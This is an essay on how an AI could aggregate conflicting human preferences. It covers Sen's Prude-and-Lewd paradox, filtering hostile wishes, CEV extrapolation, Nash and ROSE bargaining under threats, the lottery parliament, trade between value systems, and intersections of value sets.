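Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two men, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

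| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book. Prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody read it. Lewd decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it. So Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it, which beats Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so whichever outcome we pick, another one beats it.

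The problem extends beyond this book. Sen proved that no rule can give even two people one private choice each, respect every unanimous preference, and avoid such circles whatever people want.

An AI that removes preferences about other people escapes the circle by giving up unanimity. Only Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it remain, so the AI gives it to Lewd, even though both men would prefer that Prude read it. If each man scores his best outcome at 10, his middle one at 6 and his worst at 0, the AI has chosen the outcome with the lowest total, 6. Simple addition would give the book to Prude, with a total of 16, and make him read it although he finds it disgusting.

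How much this counts against filtering depends on whether unanimous agreement still matters when it rests on nosy or hostile wishes. If two equal peoples hate each other enough, everyone prefers having no hospitals to having two good ones. A filter would overrule them all, and most of us would be glad. Anyone who accepts this no longer holds that an AI must follow every unanimous preference, but can still require it to follow unanimous preferences among those that remain after filtering.

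Overruling Prude and Lewd is harder to defend, since neither would come to much harm. They could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd goes without. But each would be tempted to cheat, Prude by skipping pages and Lewd by finding another copy, so somebody would have to supervise their reading.

### Letting people disown their hatred

Designers could let people reject their own hostile preferences instead of choosing which ones to ignore. For example, Yudkowsky's extrapolation of Fred would leave out Fred's wish to kill Steve because Fred would reject it.

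Fred already believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. An AI that can examine his mind also finds that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. It predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings don't exist. It also discovers from his past that he hated Steve before he found the justification.

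Nobody has to list hatred as a preference to remove, because Fred already disapproves of his own. But it might take a lot of education and argument before the present Fred agreed to give up his plan. Yudkowsky wouldn't trust one human being to assume that agreement on another's behalf. He thinks that if Fred hears a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept this, because people are too fond of running each other's lives for their own good. He would let an AI go further, which would leave Fred depending on a prediction about himself that he currently rejects.

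Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes how pointless hostility can arise. We may reasonably resent a bad teacher, then many years later feel the same resentment towards a stranger with a similar accent. A Northerner robbed by a Southerner might come to dislike all Southerners in this way, and she might stop if she understood why she disliked them. Harsanyi sets aside preferences that rest on mistakes, as well as spurious ones, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone pretends to have because it is fashionable.

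Programmers could tell the AI to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. Yudkowsky objects that they would be relying on their own judgement that compassion is good and hatred is bad. That judgement comes from a human mind, and he would rather have the AI extrapolate humanity's ability to make such judgements than copy the programmers' conclusions. He also distrusts short lists of principles because, if human values have hundreds of parts and programmers write down ten, the AI will violate the rest.

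This second worry applies more to a list of things to pursue than to a list of things to ignore, because if programmers forget to exclude spite, the AI treats spite as it would have without the list. But programmers can also exclude too much. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, and a Southerner whose family lost its farm to a Northern landlord has good reason to feel it. An AI that ignored her resentment might also ignore her complaint about losing the farm.

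Extrapolation works well for Fred because he already wants to stop hating. Another person might believe she owes it to her murdered brothers to hate their killers' whole people. If she knew more and thought for longer, she might hate them just as much and defend her hatred better. Goodin's appeal to what people wish they wanted also fails in her case, because she wants to want revenge. Yudkowsky admits he would not help people get certain things even if their extrapolated wishes agreed on them, and he thinks an AI should refuse too. He calls this one person's opinion, but it is hard to see how an AI could refuse without a standard other than what people would want on reflection.

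People also launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently than they had said they would, because their concern for the community grew during the meetings. An AI's makers might therefore do better to collect preferences at public meetings than in private. They would have to invite both peoples, though, because a meeting of Northerners alone might increase concern only for the North.

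### Does a violent origin discredit a value?

Some hostility might be suspect because of where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The premises are that selection shaped some of our values and that it favours values that help creatures reproduce, whether or not those values are morally true. If both premises are true, we have no more reason to trust those values than to trust the belief about baobabs.

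If distrust of outsiders spread because distrustful groups won more fights, the fact that nearly everyone feels it is poor evidence that outsiders deserve it. Dale and Saad suggest that arguments like this could justify removing some values from an AI's target or changing their weights. They also suggest that designers might refuse to count any preferences of people thoroughly shaped by discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders. This second proposal is much harsher than Harsanyi's filter, because a bigoted Northerner would lose her say over her own medical care as well as over the Southerners'.

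The argument is also hard to limit to hostile preferences. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, kindness to neighbours and hostility to strangers spread together because groups with both won wars. If spreading this way discredits the hostility, it should discredit the kindness too. Dale and Saad observe that beliefs about fairness may have spread because they helped people cooperate, which could cast doubt on our ideas of a fair procedure, presumably including the idea that everyone should count equally. They also warn that an AI trained to reject favouritism towards one's own group might go on to reject sound beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

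One reply is that kindness can be justified on other grounds and hostility can't. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whose work Dale and Saad cite, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. But an AI that took this argument to its conclusion might, when acting for a mother, give her child no more weight than a stranger's, and she would probably think it had misunderstood her. It is also uncertain whether our ancestors fought often enough for war to have shaped their values.

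A deeper difficulty is that preferences, unlike beliefs, can't be false. If a Northerner believes that Southerners are treacherous, learning why she believes it may give her a reason to stop, but that may not work if she simply wants them to suffer. Most of us like sugar because it helped our ancestors survive, and nobody ignores our taste for cake because of that. Dale and Saad make the related point that etiquette survives debunking because its rules depend on our attitudes.

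If an AI's target is simply what people want, the evolutionary history of a feeling should matter mainly to the extent that people think it matters. Some people would want the AI to discount a feeling if they knew it had spread through war, and extrapolating their preferences would take this into account. Others wouldn't care. The harm hatred does to the people who are hated is a much better reason to discount it, and would be just as good a reason if hatred had evolved in peacetime.

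### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg proposes instead that each person should have a meaningful say over which preferences about her the AI adopts. A daughter can accept her mother's hope that she will be happy and reject a stranger's hope that she will suffer. Two chess players can accept each other's wish to win. The AI doesn't have to work out whether a wish comes from love, rivalry or spite, because the person the wish is about decides whether it counts.

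We can state this precisely in simple cases. Suppose an outcome consists of separate descriptions of each person's life, with xⱼ describing the life of person j. Person i's utility is then:

Uᵢ = sᵢ(xᵢ) + the sum of aᵢⱼ(xⱼ) over everyone else

Here sᵢ is what i wants for her own life, and aᵢⱼ is what she wants for j's. Each person j deletes any aᵢⱼ she doesn't accept before the remaining preferences are added. In the town of 70 Northerners and 30 Southerners, everyone would delete the other group's hostile wishes about them. The sum would then be 70N + 30S, and the AI would have no reason to close either hospital.

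This version handles crime sensibly. A burglar could delete other people's wish that he suffer in prison, but not a householder's wish to be safe in her home, because that wish is about her own life. It also solves the problem of the missionaries, since a person who doesn't want to convert can delete their wish to convert her.

However, she can't delete a wish that doesn't mention her. The landowner who profits from forced labour wants only to be rich, and the labourers can't delete that wish. If enough landowners gained enough from the labour, an AI that added up the remaining wishes could still force people to work. Babies can't delete anything, so someone has to do it for them, as parents and guardians do in Hibbard's design. For people who don't exist yet, the AI would have to predict what they would reject.

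The formula also fails when a preference concerns something people share, such as who governs the city, which affects every resident and isn't part of any one person's life. If any resident may delete a wish about it, all such wishes disappear, and the AI might again give the city to one side for the sake of a single hospital bed. If no resident may delete one, the larger group can impose its wishes on the smaller. A say weaker than a veto might avoid both results, but a designer would need a number for how much weaker, and "meaningful" doesn't provide one.

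With vetoes, Prude and Lewd would each delete the other's wish about what he himself reads, so Lewd would get the book, and both would again prefer that Prude had it. They could do better by trading, with each agreeing to let the other's wish stand. But if people can trade their vetoes, they can also be forced to give them up. Northerners who control the city's water could offer to keep it running if Southerners stop vetoing Northern wishes about how Southerners should live.

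## Bargaining between groups and the power of threats

When Northerners threaten to cut off the water unless Southerners give up their vetoes, the two peoples are bargaining. An AI's makers could use bargaining as the aggregation rule. They would leave everyone's wishes unchanged, including hostile ones, and have the AI carry out a deal that the groups would accept.

Even groups that disagree deeply can both do better by making a deal than by fighting. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who value wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Each side expects a value of 50 from a fight in which the winner takes all. If the welfarists use only the methods that do least damage to what the ecologists value, each side gets 60 for certain. Both sides can gain the extra 10 because their values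 aren't exact opposites. Two peoples who cared only about who governs a city could avoid the losses of a war by compromising, but they might gain little else.

### Maximising a product

Usually many deals are better for both sides than no deal, so a bargaining rule has to pick one. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Let *a* and *b* be the two parties' utilities from a deal, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ their utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

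(*a* − *a*₀) × (*b* − *b*₀)

among those that leave neither party worse off than disagreement.

This avoids the problem that sums have with scales. If we double every number on A's scale, we double every product, so the same deal still wins. Nobody has to decide how a Northerner's utility compares with a Southerner's. With the utilities from the first section, where war is worth 0 to both peoples, Northern rule scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, shared rule 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and Southern rule 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Nash's rule therefore picks shared rule, whereas adding with equal weights gave the city to the South. If the AI may also draw lots, about a 58 percent chance of shared rule and a 42 percent chance of Southern rule scores slightly higher, at 0.44. However, Harsanyi's axioms forbid preferring a lottery to both of its prizes.

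But the outcome now depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose A and B have 100 units to share, and each one's utility is the number of units they get. If they get nothing without a deal, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the product is largest when each gets 50.

Now suppose B can hurt A if there is no deal. A would lose the equivalent of 60 units, and B would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. Compared with that outcome, sharing out the 100 units creates a total gain of 170. The product of the two gains is largest when they are equal, so each side gains 85. A ends up with −60 + 85 = 25, and B with −10 + 85 = 75.

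If B enjoys hurting A and would gain 10 from it instead of losing 10, the total gain from a deal is 150. Each side gains 75, which leaves A with 15 and B with 85.

In general, A gets half of 100 + *a*₀ − *b*₀, as long as that lies between 0 and 100. B therefore gains from any threat that would hurt A more than it would hurt B, without having to carry it out. A can respond by acquiring the same weapon. If both would use their weapons when talks failed, disagreement would leave each of them at −70, and each would again get 50, minus whatever it had spent on weapons. Groups that expect an AI to bargain for them could start arming before the AI exists.

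Nash's rule takes the disagreement point as given, so the designers would have to decide whether B would really give up 10 to hurt A once talks had failed and there was nothing left to win. If B enjoys hurting A, the designers have good reason to believe the threat.

### A parliament with a lottery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a kind of parliament for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates, who bargain over what the person should do. In a parliamentary version of CEV, the delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes instead. They negotiate as if one vote, drawn at random, would decide everything unless they reached a deal.

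The lottery gives minorities something to bargain with, because any delegate might win the draw and so everyone has a reason to offer concessions to everyone else. Under majority rule, a solid 51 percent can outvote the other 49 percent and has no reason to offer them anything. A group can also concentrate its influence on the questions it cares about most. Arbital's discussion of CEV gives this as a reason for animal-rights activists not to worry. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply their other wants, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

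Thomas Cederborg pointed out that the lottery also gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the page in 2023. His example is a group, making up 1 percent of the population, that would like to create Hell for everyone else. They would actually do this if they won the draw, rather than just threatening it to win concessions.

Suppose ordinary people all want the same Heaven, and each values Heaven at 1, nothing at 0, and Hell at −100. The draw gives each of them a 99 percent chance of Heaven and a 1 percent chance of Hell, which is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore accept a deal that gave the entire future to the 1 percent, as long as the 1 percent agreed not to hurt them.

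The table repeats the calculation for groups with milder ambitions, assuming that half the future's resources would buy ordinary people half of Heaven.

| What everyone else gets if the 1 percent win the draw | Largest share of the future the 1 percent can demand |
|---|---|
| 0 (they keep everything but hurt nobody) | 1% |
| −10 | 11% |
| −50 | 51% |
| −99 or worse | 100% |

A greedy group can demand only its fair share, while a group that wants to torture everybody can demand the lot.

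The 1 percent won't necessarily get everything they can demand. Suppose we follow Nash's rule and choose the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the lottery. Suppose also that the 1 percent get nothing out of other people's Heaven, and would enjoy owning the whole future harmlessly half as much as they would enjoy Hell. They then get about 3 percent of the future if Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, 12 percent if it is 1,000 times as bad, and all of it if it is about 10,000 times as bad. This weakens Cederborg's conclusion but doesn't reverse it, and an AI powerful enough to build Hell could probably make it very bad. If the 1 percent want only other people's suffering, they will reject any harmless offer and hold out for their one chance in a hundred of getting Hell.

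Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations. He added that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to build CEV. The difficulty is that designers who made intensity count for less would weaken both the animal-rights activists and the people who want Hell, since both groups get their power from caring intensely about something.

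### Trying to leave threats out

The simplest remedy is a disagreement point without threats. Designers could assume that if talks fail, each side will do whatever suits it best, without trying to influence the other. If hurting A would leave B 10 worse off, B is assumed to do nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and A gets 50.

This goes wrong when B is nearly indifferent to hurting A. If B would lose a tenth of a unit by hurting A, B would leave A alone if they failed to agree, and A gets 50 from the bargain. If B would instead gain a tenth of a unit, B would hurt A, so the disagreement point is (−60, 0.1) and A gets about 20. A trivial change in B's feelings reduces A's share by about 30 units, which gives B a good reason to learn to enjoy hurting A.

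Designers could instead fix the disagreement point, for example at equal shares or at the current situation. New threats would then achieve nothing, but whoever picked the point would decide much of the result. Choosing the current situation favours whichever group already governs the city, and so does restricting the AI to Pareto improvements on that situation.

The ROSE value, from a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, is a more ambitious attempt. Its inventor wanted to improve on an older rule, the CoCo value. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that the CoCo value calculates everyone's payoff from imaginary contests between coalitions. Each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus its rivals', so hurting a rival counts as much as helping itself.

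To see the difference, suppose that the South controls a dam and the North can do nothing except offer money. The South has three ways to run the dam, with these values in money:

| How the South runs the dam | Value to the North | Value to the South |
|---|---|---|
| The way the South likes best | 10 | 40 |
| The way with the highest total | 60 | 30 |
| Flooding Northern farms | −60 | 35 |

Under the CoCo value, flooding is the South's best move in the contest because it puts the South 95 ahead. The two sides then move to the option with the highest total, 90, and split the improvement equally, which leaves the South with 92.5 and the North with −2.5. Under the ROSE value, the North assumes that the South would otherwise choose what it likes best and get 40. The North therefore gives the South a little over 10 to choose the second option. The South ends up with about 40 and the North with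 about 50, so the South gains nothing from being able to flood the farms.

When several parties can act, the rule puts them in a random order. The earlier parties assume the later ones will simply serve their own interests, and give them the least it takes to win their cooperation. Later parties keep whatever gains are left. Each party's ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is its average payoff over all possible orders.

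The ROSE value's inventor has proved several results about it, all of which assume that the parties can pay each other in a common currency. The parties never waste an available gain, and each gets at least what it could secure alone, whatever the others did. Small changes in preferences cause only small changes in payoffs, so B no longer profits much from acquiring a slight taste for cruelty. If everyone gets a set of buttons that destroy other people's utility, nobody's payoff changes. In cases like the dam, where one side acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five requirements of this kind.

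Other parts of the proposal are less settled. When both sides can act, the proof that this is the only acceptable rule depends on axioms that even the rule's inventor doesn't find obvious. When people can't pay each other, nobody has shown that the method always gives an answer, and sometimes it gives several, so the parties would have to bargain again over which to use.

The proof about destructive buttons also covers only harm that the victim can't avoid by acting differently. Most threats are conditional, like a threat to flood the farms unless the North gives up the city. Conditional threats still benefit the threatener under ROSE, although the gain is proportional to what the threatener wants, not to how much the victim would suffer. ROSE's inventor later announced a different rule that provably withstands conditional threats, though a lot of work remained.

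We can apply the bargaining version of ROSE to the 100 units. Each side's largest possible claim is the most it could take before the other would rather have no deal. Both sides give up the same amount from their largest claim. If hurting A would leave B worse off by 10, either side could claim all 100, because the other would rather get nothing than have no deal, so each gets 50. If B enjoys hurting A, B would refuse any share below 10, so A can claim only 90. A then gets 45 and B gets 55, which is much better for A than the 15 it gets under Nash's rule.

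A does this well only because it has nothing else to give. If both sides could also pay from their savings, B could claim up to 160 and A up to 110. A would then get 25 again under the costly threat.

ROSE bargains also leave both sides at least as well off as a coin toss that lets the winner choose. This coin toss resembles the lottery that Cederborg attacked, except that the winner can't push the loser below the disagreement point. People who want Hell therefore couldn't impose it through the bargain, as long as the designers guaranteed that everyone else would get something better than Hell if the groups failed to agree.

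### Do people prefer sums or products?

When nobody is making threats, Nash's rule may match people's idea of a good compromise better than addition does. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to imagine advising their local health department. Each question described three groups and three proposals, and participants chose the best compromise. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, reduce medical bills, or lengthen lives.

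In the main set of questions, the groups were equal in size and every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. For example, one proposal might save the first group $1 per medical visit and the other two $101 each, while another might save all three groups $51 each. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

The two rules usually pick the same proposal. They differed in only 162 of 19,657 possible questions of this kind, but in 17 percent of questions when the benefits were random numbers from 1 to 101. Participants answered 18 of the 162 questions, each set in four health contexts. One group saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum filled the largest area. Another saw a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest product filled the largest volume. A third group saw both charts, and a fourth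 saw neither. Each group had 102 participants.

| Charts shown | Answers that chose the largest product | Answers that chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Guessing would give each rule about 33 percent. Even the area chart, which should have helped the sum, didn't make people choose it.

To test whether participants just liked equality, Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that carried a penalty for inequality, and with a rule that does the most for the worst-off group. Participants preferred the product's choice to that of either rule. But when the sum and the product agreed on the right answer, participants without charts chose it only 42 percent of the time, so many were probably struggling with the numbers. GPT-4, given the same test, also favoured the product when the rules disagreed.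 In the main set, when the rules agreed, it beat chance in only one of the four versions.

More importantly for an AI that serves hostile peoples, every proposal in the study gave every group some benefit, and no group could hurt another. The results therefore support multiplying gains measured from a starting point where no group harms another. Participants were never asked whether A should accept 25 units because B had threatened harm.

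*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes a way to train language models to negotiate by having them deliberate over conflicting values. The training objective is Collective Agency, defined as the continual expansion of agency, so the paper does not address which compromises people find best.

### Trade between value systems

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought doubt that most people will ever agree on what is good, even with superintelligent advisers. They think the most likely route to a nearly ideal future is trade between people who disagree. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, and a small group wants as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the small group have every other galaxy, and both would get almost everything they wanted.

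Groups can also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent AI might make such deals much easier by searching for them and writing contracts that nobody can break.

Trade works best between people who want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Although Annie and Bob seem to have more in common with each other, each could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Northerners and Southerners who both long to govern the same city are in Annie and Bob's position. If the Southerners mainly wanted the port's revenue, they could quickly make a deal with the Northerners.

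The timing of a bargain also matters, because prosperity could make a compromise over the city harder, even though it usually makes compromise easier. People who are short of ordinary goods can get most of what they want from a modest share of resources. Once they are very rich, they have only insatiable wishes left, which other groups can't satisfy without giving up a lot. Northerners might trade their claim to the city for hospitals while they are poor, but they might refuse every offer once they have all the hospitals they could use.

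Threats could destroy much of what trade achieves. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. A footnote adds that Alice could also threaten to withhold something Bob values, but threatening harm usually gives her more leverage for the same resources.

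Even a few executed threats could be disastrous. Suppose groups use 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is worth at most 99 − 1 = 98 percent of what it could have been. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth at most 99 − 100 = −1 percent, which is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, decent people may lose most of their resources to extortion, because they are less willing to make threats themselves.

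One response to threats is to ban them, as most legal systems already do with blackmail and extortion. Existing law doesn't exclude all threats, though, which suggests that it is hard to define which ones to ban. Forethought is also unsure that groups with different values would all accept a system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that such a system would last. Majority rule doesn't solve the problem either, since a majority can ban things that only a minority values.

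In a short summary of the essay, Will MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 percent of its possible value. One reader replied in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that this counts against aiming for a nearly perfect future. If agreement is unlikely and threats could ruin trade, we might do better to keep improving society from where it is. This challenge seems fair, because a group that aims only for steady improvement has less to lose when a grand bargain fails.

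Another reader asked why the essays assume that the future will be good. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely or unimportant. He also thought people could reasonably expect a great future through trade if each side can provide what the other wants while giving up little. That could be true of a people that wants good hospitals, but not of two peoples that would each give up almost anything else for the same city.

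## Intersection and union of value sets

A bargain over the city will probably fail if each people would give up almost anything else to govern it. The makers of an AI could avoid bargaining by giving the AI only the values that both peoples hold, which is the intersection of their values. They could instead tell it to serve every value that either people holds, which is the union.

Suppose Northerners and Southerners both value safety and health, but each group also wants schools in its own language and to rule the city alone. The intersection contains only safety and health, so an AI following it would look after both but have no instructions about who governs. The union also includes each group's wishes about schools and rule. An AI could run both kinds of school, but it couldn't let each group rule the city alone, so no outcome satisfies the whole union.

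Let Vᵢ be the set of values that group i holds. The intersection, V₁ ∩ V₂ ∩ … ∩ Vₙ, contains the values that every group holds. The union, V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ, contains the values that at least one group holds.

A list of values isn't enough for an AI to decide what to do when two values on the list conflict. If the city can afford only a flood wall or a new hospital ward, both peoples may value safety and health and still disagree about which to build. An AI that has to choose needs a ranking of outcomes, and intersection and union are defined slightly differently for rankings. The intersection of several rankings puts outcome x above outcome y when at least one group prefers x and no group prefers y. The union puts x above y when at least one group prefers x.

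The table applies both definitions to the preferences from the first section, where each people ranks its own rule first, then shared rule, then the other people's rule, and war last.

| Comparison | Northerners prefer | Southerners prefer | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three governments, or war | The government | The government | Government above war | Government above war |
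| Northern or Southern rule | Northern | Southern | Unranked | Each above the other |
| Northern or shared rule | Northern | Shared | Unranked | Each above the other |
| Shared or Southern rule | Shared | Southern | Unranked | Each above the other |

A ranking with gaps like these is a partial ordering, which is transitive but not complete. Amartya Sen argued that partial orderings are still useful because people can often agree that one option is worse without agreeing about all the others. Here the partial ordering is enough to rule out war.

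The makers can find the intersection without a common scale or weights. Every sum with positive weights preserves its rankings, and the three comparisons it leaves unranked are those where the choice of weights decided the winner. After variance normalisation, Bob's single wish could outvote billions, but the intersection gives him no extra power because one objector can block him. But Bob can also block everyone else. If one small faction prefers war to Southern rule, the AI no longer has any reason to prevent a war by giving the city to the South.

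A move to an outcome that ranks higher under the intersection of people's values is a Pareto improvement. An AI limited to such moves favours whoever already governs the city.

### The same words for opposite demands

Whether two peoples share a value can depend on its wording. Every loyal Northerner and every loyal Southerner would sign the sentence "My people should rule the city." An AI that collected signed sentences would put this one in the intersection, and would then have to work out which group "my people" refers to.

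| Value, as a designer might record it | Do both peoples accept it? | Can an AI act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The city should have a just government | Yes | No, if each people thinks only its own government would be just |
| A people should govern its own homeland | Yes | No, because both call the city their homeland |
| Children should learn in their own language | Yes | Yes, by running both kinds of school |
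| The North should govern the city | Only Northerners | Yes, but the value isn't shared |

A designer can make the intersection of people's values larger by describing the values vaguely, or smaller by asking for details. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes how Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents on AI ethics and found them converging on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed about what these principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. For example, one person may take "fairness" to mean that AI systems should be free of harmful bias, while another may also want a say in who gets the profits. Gabriel cites Brent Mittelstadt's warning that agreement on such broad principles can hide deep political disagreement.

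Replacing "my", "our" and "own" with names exposes most of these false agreements. "My people should rule" becomes "the North should rule" in one list and "the South should rule" in the other, and both drop out of the intersection. Unfortunately, the values about schools drop out too, because only Northerners want Northern schools.

Rankings handle this better. If a Northern school would take nothing from the Southerners, Northerners prefer the city with the school and nobody prefers the city without it, so the intersection of rankings puts the city with the school higher. The intersection still doesn't rank who governs. Asking each people to rank fully described outcomes is therefore safer than comparing their lists of principles. The makers still lose some agreement, since two peoples who both value safety and health may rank the flood wall and the hospital ward differently.

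### How fast agreement shrinks

With more than two groups, the intersection can become very small. Suppose each group accepts each of 100 values with probability 0.9, independently of the other groups. On average, ten groups would then have about 35 values in common (100 × 0.9¹⁰), and fifty groups would have about 0.5 (100 × 0.9⁵⁰).

The set of rankings that all groups share would shrink even faster if the groups' rankings were unrelated. If groups order a pair of outcomes at random, two groups agree half the time, and ten all agree one time in 512. Whatever the probabilities are, adding another group can never enlarge an intersection of value sets.

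The same reasoning applies to laws. A commenter on the forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) suggests letting an AI obey the relevant human authority within the limits that the most restrictive major legal systems place on governments. If this means combining everything that any major country forbids its government to do (a union), the AI may do only what all of them permit (an intersection). Another commenter replies that this would change a lot, since capital punishment might become unconstitutional in a country overnight.

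But groups don't accept values independently, because their members belong to one species and face many of the same problems. Suppose that every group accepts 80 of the 100 values, and accepts each of the other 20 with probability 0.5. The average rate of acceptance is still 0.9, but the groups now share about 80 values, whether there are ten groups, fifty or five hundred. The number of shared values therefore depends on whether disagreement is spread across all the values or concentrated on a few.

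The evidence suggests that much of what people share is how they rank values and acts. Schwartz and Bardi found that nations rank broad values in much the same order, and *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* mentions another ranking that most people in most cultures accept, in which murder is worse than assault, which is worse than theft, which is worse than voluntary trade. Its author, who has studied evolutionary psychology for 30 years, is otherwise pessimistic about finding agreement.

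A strict intersection is still fragile. If an AI kept only values that no society opposes, the single report that people in Chuuk admire open theft would make it drop respect for property. If it kept only values with recorded approval everywhere, it would also drop respect for property, because Curry and colleagues found no record of some societies approving of it.

One remedy is to accept a value when nearly all groups hold it. In the independent case with fifty groups, requiring 45 acceptances instead of 50 raises a value's chance of being accepted from half a percent to about 62 percent. But up to five groups can then be overruled on any question, and they may be the same five every time. If the fifty groups are forty-five Northern clans and five Southern ones, the relaxed rule awards the city to the North even if every Southern clan objects.

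### Three ways to look for agreement

Yudkowsky's essay on CEV contains a rule of this relaxed kind. Coherence, in his sense, increases as more people actively agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and it decreases as more people actively disagree. A wish counts for less if it is muddled, meaning the person would be dissatisfied either way, or spread, meaning the AI can't predict what the person would come to want. A Northerner who demands the city but would be appalled by the fighting needed to take it has a muddled wish.

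The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and people could block an agreement more easily than create one. Yudkowsky illustrates this caution with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant and far wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The same reasoning would protect both peoples' temples from demolition, which a plain sum of their values does not guarantee.

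Yudkowsky's rule is less helpful in deciding who governs. He gives no thresholds, so suppose the AI needs 80 percent of people to bring something about and 20 percent to prevent it. Each half of the population can then stop the other from governing the city but can't obtain it for itself. If both halves are also disgusted by shared rule, enough people object for the AI to prevent rule by the North, rule by the South and shared rule, which is impossible if these are the only possible governments. Yudkowsky's rule requires more agreement to exclude a wide range of futures than a narrow one, and "the North governs" covers a very wide range. So the answer depends on how finely the AI divides up the future, as it did in Bob's case. When wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or to shut itself down, instead of guessing.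 That is sensible engineering, but it leaves either the present rulers or a programmer in charge of the city.

A threshold for agreement can be too low or too high. If it is too low, 99 percent of people might agree to kill the remaining 1 percent. Raising it protects the 1 percent, but could also let a minority who think that death is good for people stop an AI from curing old age. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* supposes that billions of people regard mortality as natural and necessary, and might consider an AI that invented regenerative medicine evil.

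Roger Dearnaley's forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* looks for common values in biology. He thinks CEV is too loosely defined to start a research programme, because nobody can tell whether the extrapolation would settle on a single answer. He would instead define human values as the preferences about outcomes that our species evolved, and have AIs identify them by completing the science of evolutionary psychology. He admits that much of the field currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test.

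On this account, evolved moral intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering. Killing all the humans ranks almost last, and most people favour fairness and condemn incest. But the intuitions leave many questions open, including how far a society should favour individual rights over group cohesion. Many different utility functions are compatible with them, and Dearnaley would be content with an AI that used any of these. He describes the remaining freedom as a lot of good design choices, and how to govern the city would be one of them.

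A commenter objected that people also evolved to favour their own tribe and that concern for everyone is a late and strange development, so an AI that inferred values from our evolutionary past would probably learn tribalism. Dearnaley agrees that people were tribal on the African savannah, but replies that intelligent people should count the whole species and its pets as their tribe in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now.

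The objection seems stronger than the reply. Saying that an evolved feeling no longer suits our circumstances means judging it by what people would want if they thought about it, which is extrapolation again. Dearnaley accepts this in other cases, such as our evolved love of sugar, where he would have an AI ask what we would want to do about it on reflection. He also describes the evolved social compact as a promise to respect other people's interests "so long as they're not in direct conflict" with one's own, and the groups' interests directly conflict over the city.

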